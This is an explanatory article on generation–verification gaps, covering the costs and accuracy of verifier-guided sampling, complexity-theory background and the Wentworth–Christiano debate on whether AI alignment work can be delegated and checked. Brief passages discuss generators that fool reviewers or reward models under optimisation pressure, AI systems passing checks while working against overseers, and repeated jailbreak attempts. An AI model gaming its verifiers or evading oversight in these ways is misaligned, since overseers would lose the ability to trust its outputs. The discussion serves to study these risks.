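# Generation–verification gaps and the economics of verifier-guided sampling

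## Samples, verifiers and the two meanings of the gap

In verifier-guided sampling, a person or program tries to get more correct answers from an AI model by drawing several answers to the same problem, checking them, and keeping one that passes. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a second attempt at a problem usually differs from the first. For many problems, checking an answer takes less work than finding one. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested the method in *Large Language Monkeys* on mathematics and programming, with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. Whether the method is worth using depends on how often the model is right, how often the check is wrong, and how much each attempt and each check costs.

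### One problem, solved one time in ten

Suppose a model has a one-in-ten chance of solving a mathematics problem, and a checker can tell right answers from wrong ones without error. The model is the generator. The checker is the verifier, a term that covers anything that accepts, rejects or scores a candidate answer. The one-in-ten chance is the solve rate, p. It depends on both the model and the problem, so the same model may have a solve rate of 0.9 on one problem and zero on another.

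The generator answers the same prompt repeatedly, with some randomness in its choice of words and without access to earlier attempts. The verifier then checks each candidate. The procedure also needs a way to choose among candidates if several pass, and a way to decide when to stop sampling.

If each draw has a probability p = 0.1 of being correct, the first correct answer arrives on the tenth draw on average, but the number of draws needed varies widely. The chance that N independent draws contain at least one correct answer is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is 65% for ten draws. It takes 22 draws to reach 90% and 44 to reach 99%. Over a set of problems, the share with at least one correct answer among N candidates is called coverage, or pass@N. Coverage is the accuracy a perfect verifier would achieve, so it is an upper bound for any real verifier.

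Rejection sampling draws candidates until the verifier accepts one. Best-of-N draws a fixed number of candidates and keeps the one with the highest score, which suits verifiers that score candidates instead of just accepting or rejecting them. Majority voting, also known as self-consistency, uses no separate verifier and picks the most common final answer. In the problem above, the right answer wins with 10% of the votes if the wrong attempts scatter over dozens of different answers. But if three attempts in ten make the same mistake, that mistake wins, and drawing more candidates only makes this outcome more certain.

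Real verifiers err in both directions. The true acceptance rate, t, is how often the verifier accepts a correct candidate, and the false acceptance rate, f, is how often it accepts a wrong one. If t is 0.9, f is 0.05 and the share of candidates that are correct, p, is 0.1, then out of 1,000 candidates for the problem, the verifier accepts 90 of the 100 correct ones and 45 of the 900 wrong ones. The acceptance rate, s = tp + f(1 − p), is therefore 13.5%. Only two thirds of the accepted answers are correct, despite the low false acceptance rate, because wrong candidates are so much more common than correct ones. This fraction, tp/s, is the precision ceiling. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves that when the system picks at random among accepted candidates, the chance of ending with a correct answer rises towards this ceiling as draws increase and never exceeds it.

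The two errors have different effects. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026), an analysis of loops that regenerate until something passes, describes rejecting correct answers as reducing throughput but not precision. This is strictly true when f is zero, because the rejections then only mean more draws. It is not quite true when f is 0.05, since halving t to 0.45 lowers the ceiling from two thirds to one half.

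### What can serve as a verifier

The simplest verifier to run is an answer key. Comparing a final answer with a stored one takes almost no compute, but somebody must have solved the problem already, which mostly confines keys to benchmarks and training. A key also doesn't check the reasoning behind an answer. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues noted that some solutions reach the right number through flawed reasoning and still count as correct. Keys also contain errors. Brown and colleagues gave 128 grade-school problems to Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a model from Meta, with 10,000 attempts at each. The model matched the key at least once on every problem but one, and for that problem the key was wrong.

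Unit tests run a piece of code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Running them usually costs little compared with calling a large model, but somebody has to write them, and they miss any fault that no test exercises. They also reject some correct code. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software issues, had test suites that gave inconsistent results on the same code. In CodeContests, a set of competition problems, 35 of the 122 problems they examined had supposedly correct solutions that failed the tests. Some of those problems had several valid outputs, but the tests accepted only one.

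A proof checker such as Lean confirms every step of a proof written in a formal language. It is fast and almost never accepts an invalid proof. Translating the problem and its proof into the formal language takes more work, and *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) notes that Lean cannot process every mathematical proof. A proof checker also cannot detect that someone has misstated a theorem, so it will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

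Where none of these fits, the verifier is usually another model, such as a trained scorer. Cobbe and colleagues built one by drawing 100 solutions to each training problem, labelling each solution correct or incorrect based on its final answer, and training a second model to predict the label. At test time they drew 100 new solutions and returned the one with the highest score. The scorer needs labelled data only for training, and then reads each candidate once. It misses whatever errors the labels missed. Such scorers, often called reward models, can also pick up irrelevant preferences, such as a preference for longer responses.

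The other option is to prompt an ordinary language model to act as judge. This requires no training, costs only the price of a call, and works on nearly any subject. But judges tend to err on the same answers. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. Adding a second and third judge helps very little on those answers.

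The remaining verifiers are people, who can assess things that nobody has written down as a test, but their attention varies and they are paid by the hour. Saad-Falcon and colleagues describe manual evaluation as often "expensive, noisy, and difficult to scale".

### Why reading costs less than writing

Even when the verifier is itself a large model, checking an answer often costs much less than generating one, because of how these models run on hardware.

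A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It can read a finished answer in parallel because all the tokens are already there, but it has to write an answer one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it. Reading and writing take roughly the same arithmetic per token, but writing takes far more memory traffic. At every step the chip must fetch the model's parameters, billions of numbers, from memory. Reading a thousand-token answer takes one such fetch, while writing it takes a thousand, and the chip's arithmetic units are idle for most of the time spent writing.

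*All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online guide How To Scale Your Model, estimates that Google's TPU v5e chip must process about 240 tokens together before arithmetic, rather than memory, becomes the bottleneck. A single prompt of ordinary length has enough tokens. Generation reaches that number only if the operator runs about 240 requests at once, which is hard to arrange outside bulk work. Repeated sampling is bulk work, as Brown and colleagues observe, because many candidates for the same prompt can run together, which makes generation less inefficient.

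The size of the difference depends on whether one measures energy or price. In *The Cost of Context*, Ruf and Detyniecki (2026) tested two small models on an Nvidia A100 chip and found that, under an optimised serving engine, writing a token took roughly 750 to 850 times as much energy as reading one. However, they ran one request at a time, which is the least favourable case for writing. The ratio in commercial prices is much smaller. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* product page lists $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists $10 and $50, so both companies charge five times as much for writing.

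At Claude Fable 5.2 prices, generating a 2,000-token answer to a 500-token problem costs 8.4 cents. Scoring that answer with a model at the same rates costs about 2 cents, since the model reads the problem and answer but outputs little more than a number. If c_g is the cost of generating one candidate and c_v is the cost of one check, the ratio r = c_v/c_g is about 0.24 here.

The verifier's cost advantage disappears if it also generates text. Many judges do better when they reason in writing before giving a verdict, but 2,000 tokens of reasoning bring the cost of the check to 10 cents, more than the candidate cost. *Understanding Inference Scaling for LLMs* (2026) reports that reasoning workloads spend the vast majority of their time in the slow, token-by-token phase. Iyengar uses a simple convention consistent with this, which charges one full generation for a judge's call and nothing for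 running tests.

### Two gaps under one name

"Generation–verification gap" has at least two meanings in the literature, and they don't always go together.

One meaning of the gap is the difference in effort between checking an answer and finding a correct one. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, gives the example of sudoku, where solving a puzzle means trying many candidates against the constraints, but checking a filled grid is trivial. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) uses a formal version from computer science, applying the term to the task of finding a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. A proposed route can be checked quickly, but there is no efficient way to find one unless P = NP, which nobody has proved or disproved.

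The other meaning is the improvement in accuracy when a verifier filters a model's candidates, which is how *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines it. In the running case, 10% of all candidates are correct and 67% of accepted ones are, so the accuracy gap is 57 percentage points. Saad-Falcon and colleagues use the same name for coverage minus the success rate actually achieved, so a large gap is bad under their definition but good under the one in *Mind the Gap*. If every problem is like this one and the model draws ten candidates for each, coverage is 65% and the success rate with the imperfect verifier is 51%, a gap of 14 points.

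A low cost of checking does not guarantee accuracy, because cost depends on the task, while accuracy depends on the particular generator and verifier. A sudoku is easy to check, but a weak model may still accept bad grids, in which case filtering gains nothing. A panel of specialists may sort a model's medical advice very accurately but be too expensive to use routinely. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, instead divide the field by whether the thing to verify is a fact, a computation or a matter of taste, and they complain that researchers refer to "the" gap across these settings without a shared vocabulary.

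### What to weigh the price of a check against

The judge that writes out its reasoning costs 10 cents per check, while a candidate costs 8.4 cents. The higher price of a check doesn't by itself mean that the money would be better spent on more candidates.

But a candidate is useful only if it is correct. At a solve rate of one in ten, generating one correct answer costs c_g/p, or 84 cents on average. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) defines this quantity, the cost of an attempt divided by its success rate, as the expected price of a correct solution. It becomes infinite when the model never succeeds. Checking an answer costs 10 cents, so producing a correct one costs about eight times as much as checking one, even though a check costs more than a single sample.

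That comparison depends mostly on the solve rate. On an easier problem with p = 0.9, a correct answer costs only 9.3 cents to generate, less than the check. The judge is then worth paying for only if the occasional wrong answer would do real harm.

The rule c_g/p is incomplete because rejection sampling also incurs the cost of checking every candidate, including the nine that fail. With an error-free verifier, the full cost of a correct answer is (c_g + c_v)/p, or $1.84 in the hard case, including $1 for checking. Whether that is a good price depends on the alternative. Erol and colleagues use a human expert's fee as their baseline. If the next-best source of a correct answer costs K, the loop is cheaper as long as c_v is below pK − c_g. For an expert who charges $20, that limit is about $1.92 per check, about 23 times the price of a candidate. These calculations leave out the verifier's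 errors, which can invalidate them if frequent, however little a check costs.

Staged checking brings the total cost closer to the simple comparison. The 2-cent scoring pass can run on all ten candidates and the 10-cent judge on only the most promising. If the first screen is good enough that the judge runs about once per correct answer, the total falls to roughly $1.14 and includes c_v only once, alongside c_g/p. Without a saving like this, checking can dominate the total cost. Saad-Falcon and colleagues cite earlier work in which improving on majority voting took 10 to 128 times as much computing per question.

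The same calculation applies to overseeing AI. If a model behaves acceptably some of the time and a checker can recognise when it does, rejecting the rest makes the output safer but requires extra samples and checks. This is one form of the alignment tax, the extra resources or lost performance involved in making a system safe. The method works only if the checker stays reliable, and *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) argues that human raters, reward models and model judges all fail once a generator is trained hard enough against them.

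## Which tasks are easier to check than to do

The most precise version of the idea that checking is easier than doing comes from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by how quickly the work they require grows with the length of the input. Complexity theorists count an algorithm as fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, such as the square or cube.

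### NP and the question it leaves open

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate that a program can check in polynomial time. The lecture slides *Exponential-Time Algorithms for NP Problems* illustrate it with Subset Sum, the problem of deciding whether some selection from a list of whole numbers adds up to a given target. The certificate is the selection. With 50 numbers, checking a proposed selection takes at most 49 additions, while trying every selection means checking about 10^15 of them. The definition doesn't require a certificate for a "no", so if no selection works, there may be no short way to prove it.

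The class P contains the problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, and all of them are also in NP. P versus NP is the question of whether the two classes are the same, which would mean that every problem with quickly checkable solutions also has a quick way to find them. The question was open when *The Status of the P versus NP Problem* (Fortnow, 2009) surveyed it, and it was still open in December 2026. In November 2026, an internal Claude model proved a related conjecture by Valiant, which says that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent of a matrix, a close relative of the determinant, grows faster than any polynomial. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* explains that this is the algebraic counterpart of P versus NP and leaves the original question open.

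Most complexity theorists expect P and NP to differ. A proof of this would have limited bearing on practical checking because it would concern the worst cases of a problem as inputs grow without limit. It would not show how common hard cases are, or how large the gap between solving and checking is for inputs of ordinary size.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis and its refutation

Researchers have used the Exponential Time Hypothesis to estimate the size of the gap. It concerns 3-SAT, a problem about formulas with true-or-false variables. Each clause in a formula lists three conditions, such as "x is true" or "y is false", and the problem is to determine whether some setting of the variables meets at least one condition in every clause. Checking a proposed setting takes one pass through the formula, while trying all the settings of n variables takes about 2^n steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo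 and Mohan Paturi proposed the hypothesis that, for some constant c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps, so even algorithms faster than trying every setting would take exponential time.

AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. An internal Claude model found the core of one algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million output tokens and no human input, according to the provenance statement of Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The internal model has no public price, but that many output tokens would cost $560 at the list price of Claude Fable 5.2. Both companies' results have formal proofs in Lean.

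The new running time is 2^O(n log log n/√log n). The exponent grows only slightly more slowly than n, but that is enough for a refutation. If we ignore the constant and take logarithms to base 2, the factor multiplying n is 1 when n is 65,536, so there is no saving, and it is still 0.13 when n is 2^10,000.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis, the standard assumption that solving 3-SAT takes fully exponential time, therefore no longer holds. Checking a solution still takes one pass, while the fastest proven method of finding one takes nearly exponential time. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) propose relying instead on an older, weaker conjecture from 1990, the Satisfiability Hypothesis. Under this conjecture, satisfiability problems of length L cannot be solved in 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε above zero, which is consistent with the new algorithms. Hundreds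 of published arguments that other problems are hard had relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Brunner and colleagues show that many of these results still hold under the older conjecture, with an arbitrarily small loss in the exponent.

The algorithms also don't carry over to NP in general. Fortnow points out in a blog post, *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), that they don't improve on the best algorithms for Subset Sum or the travelling salesman problem, which still take roughly 2^(n/2) and 2^n steps respectively. Rewriting those problems as 3-SAT adds so many variables that the saving disappears.

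The new method does not give a usable solver either. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, calculated how large a formula must be before the method beats the best existing ones. In a favourable case, counting the solutions of formulas with as many clauses as variables, the threshold is about 2^420 clauses, even after improvements that lowered it from 2^33,858. The observable universe has roughly 2^266 atoms. For 3-SAT in general, the estimated threshold is 2^(8.6 billion) variables. Majdoddin also shows that no algorithm built on the same grid-like plan can gain an advantage on general 3-SAT below about 2^6,000 variables, so better constants would not make the approach practical.

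The refutation doesn't change the amount of computation needed to solve any formula that will ever exist, but it does weaken the case for the remaining assumptions. The main evidence for the Exponential Time Hypothesis was that capable people had looked for a faster algorithm for decades without finding one, and the evidence that P differs from NP is partly of the same kind.

### Turning a checker into a solver

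In 1973 Leonid Levin described a procedure, now called universal search, that turns any fast checker into a nearly optimal solver. It runs every possible program side by side, giving each ℓ-bit program about 2^−ℓ of the total running time. The checker tests each output, and the search stops at the first one that passes.

Suppose the best solver for the problem is ℓ bits long and takes T steps, including the check. Universal search finds its answer in about 2^ℓ × T steps. The factor 2^ℓ may be huge, but it doesn't grow with the input, so the search is asymptotically as fast as the best solver. So if P equals NP, we already know a polynomial-time method for finding certificates, namely universal search.

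The constant makes the procedure useless in practice. Even a 100-byte solver is 800 bits long, which makes the constant 2^800, or about 10^240.

Repeated sampling from a language model has much the same structure, but its guesses are far better. Universal search favours candidates that short programs can produce, while a trained model favours candidates that resemble good answers in its training data. The overhead of guessing falls from a factor of 2^ℓ to a factor of 1/p, the average number of draws per correct answer. Both procedures also depend on the checker in the same way. If the checker wrongly accepts an output that a short program prints, universal search will stop there long before it reaches a real solver.

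### Wentworth's objection

The discussion so far assumes a fast checker. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objects that people who say "verification is easier than generation" usually draw the intuition from NP, which includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check. If P and NP differ, some of these problems are harder to solve than to check. That is a much weaker claim than the slogan, and it doesn't establish whether an arbitrary task has an easy check.

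The halting problem shows that checking can be harder than doing. Writing a program that halts is trivial, since a single line that prints a word will do. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide correctly, for every program it receives, whether that program eventually halts. If such a decider existed, a program could run it on its own code and then do the opposite of what it predicted, so the decider would be wrong about that program.

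In a milder case from arithmetic, anyone can multiply two large primes to produce a number with exactly two prime factors, but someone who sees only the product has no known quick way to confirm this without factoring it.

In both cases, the person generating the answer can choose a kind they understand, but the verifier has to judge any answer submitted. The difference is largest when that person is trying to get a bad answer accepted.

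One reply is that the generator should supply more than its answer. If it gives the two primes along with their product, a computer can confirm the claim at once. A program can come with a proof that it halts, or its author can avoid loops so that nobody needs a proof. More generally, checking the answer to a yes-or-no question never has to be harder than finding it if we can choose what counts as a proof, because the checker can ignore the proof and rerun the finder's method. This doesn't help an overseer much, because it guarantees only that checking takes no more work than the original task, and only for a checker who has the method.

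Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI, replied that an overseer doesn't have to decide every case. If the overseer can't tell whether a submitted program halts, they can send it back and ask for another. He compared this to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Judging a pile of 6.000001 inches would take precise instruments and a debate about what "tall" means, but the person who requested it can ask for a taller one.

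An overseer who rejects whatever is unclear keeps the false acceptance rate f low but also lowers the true acceptance rate t, which raises the cost of a correct answer under the previous section's formulas. In the earlier illustration, a correct answer costs $1.84 with an error-free verifier. If the overseer can follow only one correct answer in ten, and rejects the others along with all the wrong ones, the cost rises to $18.40, only slightly less than the $20 expert.

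The strategy also depends on overseers knowing when they are unsure. A comment under Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) distinguishes outputs that a reviewer can't assess, and so can reject, from outputs that the reviewer confidently approves after missing something. Asking again only deals with the first kind. The commenter thinks a good code reviewer rarely approves the second kind. That may be right for code from a well-meaning colleague, but a generator under pressure to pass review will tend to produce more of them.

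### What Christiano and Leike expect from delegation

Some plans for AI safety depend on whether checking is easier than doing. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI and then moved to Anthropic, has argued that evaluation is generally easier than generation, which made him optimistic about letting AI systems do alignment research while people judge the results. Christiano has a similar position, and thinks most people believe checking is easier because of daily life, not complexity theory. Reviewing a paper takes less work than writing it, investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it, and a user can tell that software is useful without being able to write it.

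Wentworth answers that these checks look easy because nobody expects them to catch everything. If reviewers faced a death sentence for missing an error, hardly anyone would consider themselves competent to review papers. Christiano responds that hardly anyone would then be competent to write papers either, and that delegation needs only a meaningful chance of catching a bad result.

They also disagree about software security, where it is often easier to write safe code than to confirm that someone else's code is safe. Christiano's explanation is that an attacker can hide a flaw in one place, while the defender has to search everywhere. He adds that a second round of checking helps, because AI systems can point out vulnerabilities that are hard to find but easy to confirm once pointed out. This resembles NP, where a "yes" answer has a certificate but a "no" answer may not. A working attack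 certifies that code has a flaw, but there is no such certificate to show that it has none. An overseer can therefore fix every flaw that an AI system reports and still have no assurance that it reported them all.

The two sides might settle the matter by looking for flaws that are hard to confirm even after someone has pointed them out. Christiano asked for examples. He had looked at entries to the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that lay people could recognise the trick fairly quickly once told of it. Wentworth thinks the shortage of counterexamples proves little, because people would mostly fail to notice them. Christiano's answer seems stronger. Difficulty comes in degrees, so researchers can look for flaws that take one, ten or a hundred hours to confirm. In some fields they can also settle a disputed claim by testing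 it, for instance by carrying out the attack.

Wentworth makes his wider case with ordinary purchases in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*. He writes that if he picked an object in his house and researched it deeply, he would usually find it bad in ways he had not noticed but would have paid to avoid. Buyers can't see these defects, so manufacturers have little reason to remove them. He expects alignment work delegated to AI systems to go wrong in the same way, and he thinks his disagreements with Christiano about AI come mainly from their different views of how easy verification is. A commenter reports the opposite, that researching popular products mostly turns up clever decisions a buyer would never have thought of.

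Christiano accepts that there are plenty of tasks in which checking is no easier than doing. His main doubt is whether they matter much for delegation. He and Wentworth disagree partly because they use different standards. A fridge with hidden defects is still far better than one its owner could build, which is enough to support Christiano's claim that delegation is worthwhile. Wentworth's complaint is that the fridge is worse than one an informed buyer would have demanded. Which standard applies to AI oversight depends on how much harm a single wrong acceptance could do. A mediocre fridge costs its owner some money, but an AI system that passes its checks while working against its overseers could do damage that no later check would undo.

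### From a millisecond to a hundred times the price

Measurements of real tasks support Christiano's concession, since the cost of a check relative to the work varies enormously.

Algebraic trapdoor problems are among the easiest to check. The setter starts from a hidden solution and builds the problem around it, much as one multiplies two primes to get a number that is hard to factor. Language models take half a minute or more to attempt one of these problems, and a program checks the answer in about a millisecond, so an attempt takes at least 30,000 times as long as a check. The time spent checking is therefore negligible, and only the number of attempts needed to get a correct answer matters.

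A program can check proposed solutions to some open problems in mathematics, such as finding a counterexample to a conjecture or an arrangement of points that beats the current record. Most open problems don't have a solution that a program can test in this way. Many conjectures say that something holds for every number or every shape. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, says that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. If it is true, no particular number can demonstrate it, so a mathematician has to offer an argument. An expert then has to read the argument, which is slow and expensive.

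A program can check a formal proof. Deciding whether a statement has a formal proof of at most a given length is a problem in NP, with the proof as the certificate. Formalisation thus provides a quick check for a mathematical question that lacked one, but translating the argument into a formal language takes work.

OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, gives an idea of how much work it takes to formalise a proof. About 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours to find a case in which a smooth flow breaks down, as TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem* reports. Formalising and verifying the proof with GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*. That is about a fifth of the time the search took, though the relative cost also depends on how many agents did the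 formalising. Long proofs written for human readers can take more work. Claude needed 11 days of largely autonomous work to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, NDTV reports, and all of it went into making the proof checkable by machine, since mathematicians had accepted the proof since the 1990s. Once a proof is formalised, people need only confirm that the formal version states the intended theorem, and a statement is usually far shorter than its proof.

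Some tasks, such as writing a factual article, cost more to check than to do. Fact-checking a generated article cost about 13 times as much as generating it for one model, and more than 100 times as much for the cheapest model. A model can write a sentence with four factual claims in a second or two, but the checker has to find and read a source for each claim. The ratio is higher for cheaper models because their claims take just as much work to look up.

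When checking an article costs 13 times as much as generating one (r = 13), a check costs less than generating a correct article only if fewer than one article in 13 is correct. At r = 100, the threshold is one in 100. Above these thresholds, checking costs more than generating a correct article. Checks make up 93% of the cost of each attempt at r = 13 and 99% at r = 100, so cheaper generation hardly lowers the total. Checking is therefore an expensive way to get more correct articles, though it may still be worth the cost where a false statement would do serious harm.

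Some tasks have no measured ratio because nobody can say what the check would be. One example from the discussion under Wentworth's post is choosing the fridge that best serves the buyer's long-term values. Another is making a product that works only if all 100 workers do their parts correctly. If it fails, a worker may be unable to tell, even afterwards, whether their own part was sound. Software ordered from a contractor is a partial case, since tools can prove code correct, but stating formally what the code should do often takes as much work as writing the code.

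One commenter objects that calling such tasks "outside NP" confuses two meanings of "problem". Counting all the solutions of a logic formula is probably also outside NP, but it's easy to describe a slow method that does it. No one can describe even a slow method for picking the right fridge, because it is hard to say what a right answer is, and more computing power would not change that.

### The verifier's law, and making a task checkable

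Jason Wei, an AI researcher, proposed in 2025 that how easily people can train AI to do a task depends on how easily they can verify it. He calls this the verifier's law, and predicts that AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. A task is easy to verify, in his sense, when people agree on what a good answer is and a check is fast, works on many answers at once and tracks quality closely. It also helps if the check can rank answers instead of only passing or failing them, because a ranking shows which attempts came closest even when none pass.

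The law concerns training, where a model produces many attempts and learns from the ones that score well, but the same properties make a task suitable for repeated sampling. The mathematical results of 2026 fit the law, since formal proof provides a dependable test in a field where few people can judge the work. But it is a rule of thumb, not a law in the sense of complexity theory. Multiplying two proposed factors checks them quickly, but that alone is no reason to expect a model to factor arbitrarily large numbers. The law excludes such cases by requiring that the task be "solvable", which makes its prediction hard to refute. It is also little help in predicting how well models judge answers without an outside test, which experiments have to measure directly.

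Wei adds that people can make a task easier to check by doing some work in advance, such as preparing an answer key or a test suite that every later check can reuse. Whether this pays off depends on how many checks share the cost. Suppose an engineer charges $200 to write a test suite for one problem. If a team samples ten candidate solutions, the suite adds $20 to the cost of each. If the problem goes into a training set and a model attempts it 10,000 times, the suite adds two cents per attempt. This is one reason training runs and benchmarks use answer keys and test suites so heavily, while a company with a single unusual problem often has a model or a person judge the answers instead.

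Another kind of preparation is to restrict what the generator may submit. Most websites don't let visitors post raw HTML, the code that web pages consist of, because it is hard to confirm that an arbitrary piece of it is harmless. They instead accept a simple formatting language that allows bold text and links but can't express an attack, so they don't need the difficult check. An overseer can restrict an AI system in the same way, by accepting only programs without unbounded loops, or only plans made of steps from an approved list. This excludes good answers that don't fit the format, which lowers the true acceptance rate just as sending back unclear answers does.

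## How the chance of a correct answer grows with more samples

Repeated sampling helps only if at least one candidate is correct, even when answers are easy to check. The number of candidates needed depends on the solve rate and how much it varies from problem to problem.

### From one problem to many

If each independent draw is correct with probability p, all N draws fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one is correct is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Reaching a target chance C therefore takes N = ln(1 − C)/ln(1 − p) draws. When p is small, that is close to ln(1/(1 − C))/p, so a 90% chance takes about 2.3/p draws and a 99% chance about 4.6/p. A problem with a solve rate of one in a thousand needs about 2,300 draws for a 90% chance, roughly a hundred times as many as one with a solve rate of one in ten.

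For a single problem, the chance of having found no correct answer falls exponentially, and every further 2.3/p draws cut it tenfold. Coverage over a whole set of problems rises more slowly. Suppose half the problems have a solve rate of 0.9 and half have 0.1. Ten draws solve nearly all of the easy half but only 65% of the hard half, or about 83% overall. If every problem had the average solve rate of 0.5, ten draws would solve 99.9% of them. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that calculating coverage from the average solve rate always overstates it when difficulty varies and N is at least two. Extra draws add nothing on problems the model has already solved, and little on problems it almost never solves.

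Iyengar gives an example using 128 problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. Based on measured solve rates, Llama-3-8B-Instruct would solve 61% of the problems at least once in ten tries. If all the problems were equally hard, its average solve rate of 27% per try would give 96%. The result is lower because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems. The other 84 make up only 66% of the set, so ten tries could hardly do much better than 61%.

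### Ten thousand attempts per problem

Those solve rates come from the founding study of large-scale repeated sampling, by Brown and colleagues (2024). They used five benchmarks: GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH, MiniF2F-MATH (problems stated formally so that Lean can check the proofs), CodeContests and SWE-bench Lite. Two sizes of Llama 3 made 10,000 attempts at each mathematics and competition-programming problem. For SWE-bench Lite, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct made 250 attempts at each issue, using an agent framework (software that lets a model search and edit a code repository).

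The researchers used the same N samples per problem to estimate coverage for smaller numbers of samples. If c of a problem's N samples are correct, the chance that k of the N, picked at random, include at least one correct sample is 1 − C(N − c, k)/C(N, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Averaging this chance over the problems gives coverage at k samples.

On SWE-bench Lite, the share of issues solved rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best system at the time used a mixture of stronger models and solved 43% with one attempt. Small models gained the most in relative terms. Gemma-2B went from 0.02% to 7.1% on CodeContests with 10,000 attempts, and Pythia-160M went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH.

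Sampling a cheap model several times could also cost less than sampling an expensive one once. Five attempts per issue with DeepSeek solved 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite for $10.80 in total. One attempt per issue solved 24.0% for $39 with GPT-4o and 26.7% for $51 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The prices and models date from 2024. An issue counts as solved if any of the five attempts passes the benchmark's own tests, so a user without such tests would need another way to choose among the five.

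On MATH, selecting a correct answer was harder than generating one. Coverage for Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues tried to select the correct answer by majority vote, by reward model score, and by a vote weighted by those scores, but the best result rose only from 40.50% to 41.41% over the same range. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) reports a similar gap on 441 hard problems. Doubling the samples from 8 to 16 raised coverage from 60.3% to 68.9%, while the accuracy of the selected answers stayed at about 38%.

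### Why many exponential curves add up to a power law

Brown and colleagues found that the formula coverage ≈ exp(aN^b) fits most of their curves. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, a is −1.33 and b is −0.43, which gives coverage of 26% with one sample, 61% with ten, 83% with 100 and 97.5% with 10,000. When coverage is high, the formula implies that the share of unsolved problems shrinks roughly in proportion to N^−0.43. This power-law decline is far slower than the exponential decline in the chance that any single problem remains unsolved.

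*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explained where the power law comes from. After N draws, a model has solved nearly all the problems with a solve rate well above 1/N and almost none of those with a rate well below it. The unsolved share is therefore roughly the share of problems with a solve rate below 1/N. If the share of problems with a solve rate below x is proportional to x^b for small x and some positive b, the unsolved share falls as N^−b.

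If solve rates are spread evenly between zero and one, the average solve rate is 0.5. The share of problems still unsolved after N draws is the average of (1 − p)^N over all solve rates p, which is 1/(N + 1). That is 9% after ten draws and 1% after 100. If every problem had a solve rate of 0.5, only 0.1% would be unsolved after ten draws.

Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse, that under mild conditions a power law in coverage implies that solve rates follow a power law near zero. They tested this explanation on Pythia models attempting 128 MATH problems and on repeated attempts to jailbreak leading models, or get them to comply with harmful requests. In both cases, the failure rate fell exponentially for each problem or prompt and as a power law on average. The exception was Llama 3 8B Instruct, whose average failure rate under attack fell faster than any power law. Attackers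 had succeeded on every prompt within the budget, so no group of very hard prompts slowed the average decline.

The exponent determines how many more samples further progress takes. Bay and Yearick point out that under a power law with exponent b, halving the unsolved share requires multiplying the number of samples by 2^(1/b). With the MATH exponent of 0.43, each halving takes about five times as many samples as the last. For DeepSeek on SWE-bench Lite, Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, estimate an exponent of 0.12, which gives a factor of about 320. This fits the original result, where 250 attempts roughly halved the unsolved share, from 84% to 44%. Halving it again would take tens of thousands of attempts per issue, if the law holds that far.

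*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that n runs per problem do not determine coverage, the share of problems solved at least once, beyond n runs, even with an unlimited number of problems. A trend measured up to n runs may therefore not hold beyond them, and forecasting further requires an assumption about solve rates too low to measure. For example, a model that fails a problem 32 times in a row might have a solve rate of zero or of 2%, since at 2% such a streak happens about half the time. Such assumptions have often worked in practice. Iyengar fitted a power law to 32 samples per problem on MATH and CodeContests, and it predicted coverage at up to 8,192 samples with an average error of 2.6 percentage points.

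### What holds coverage down

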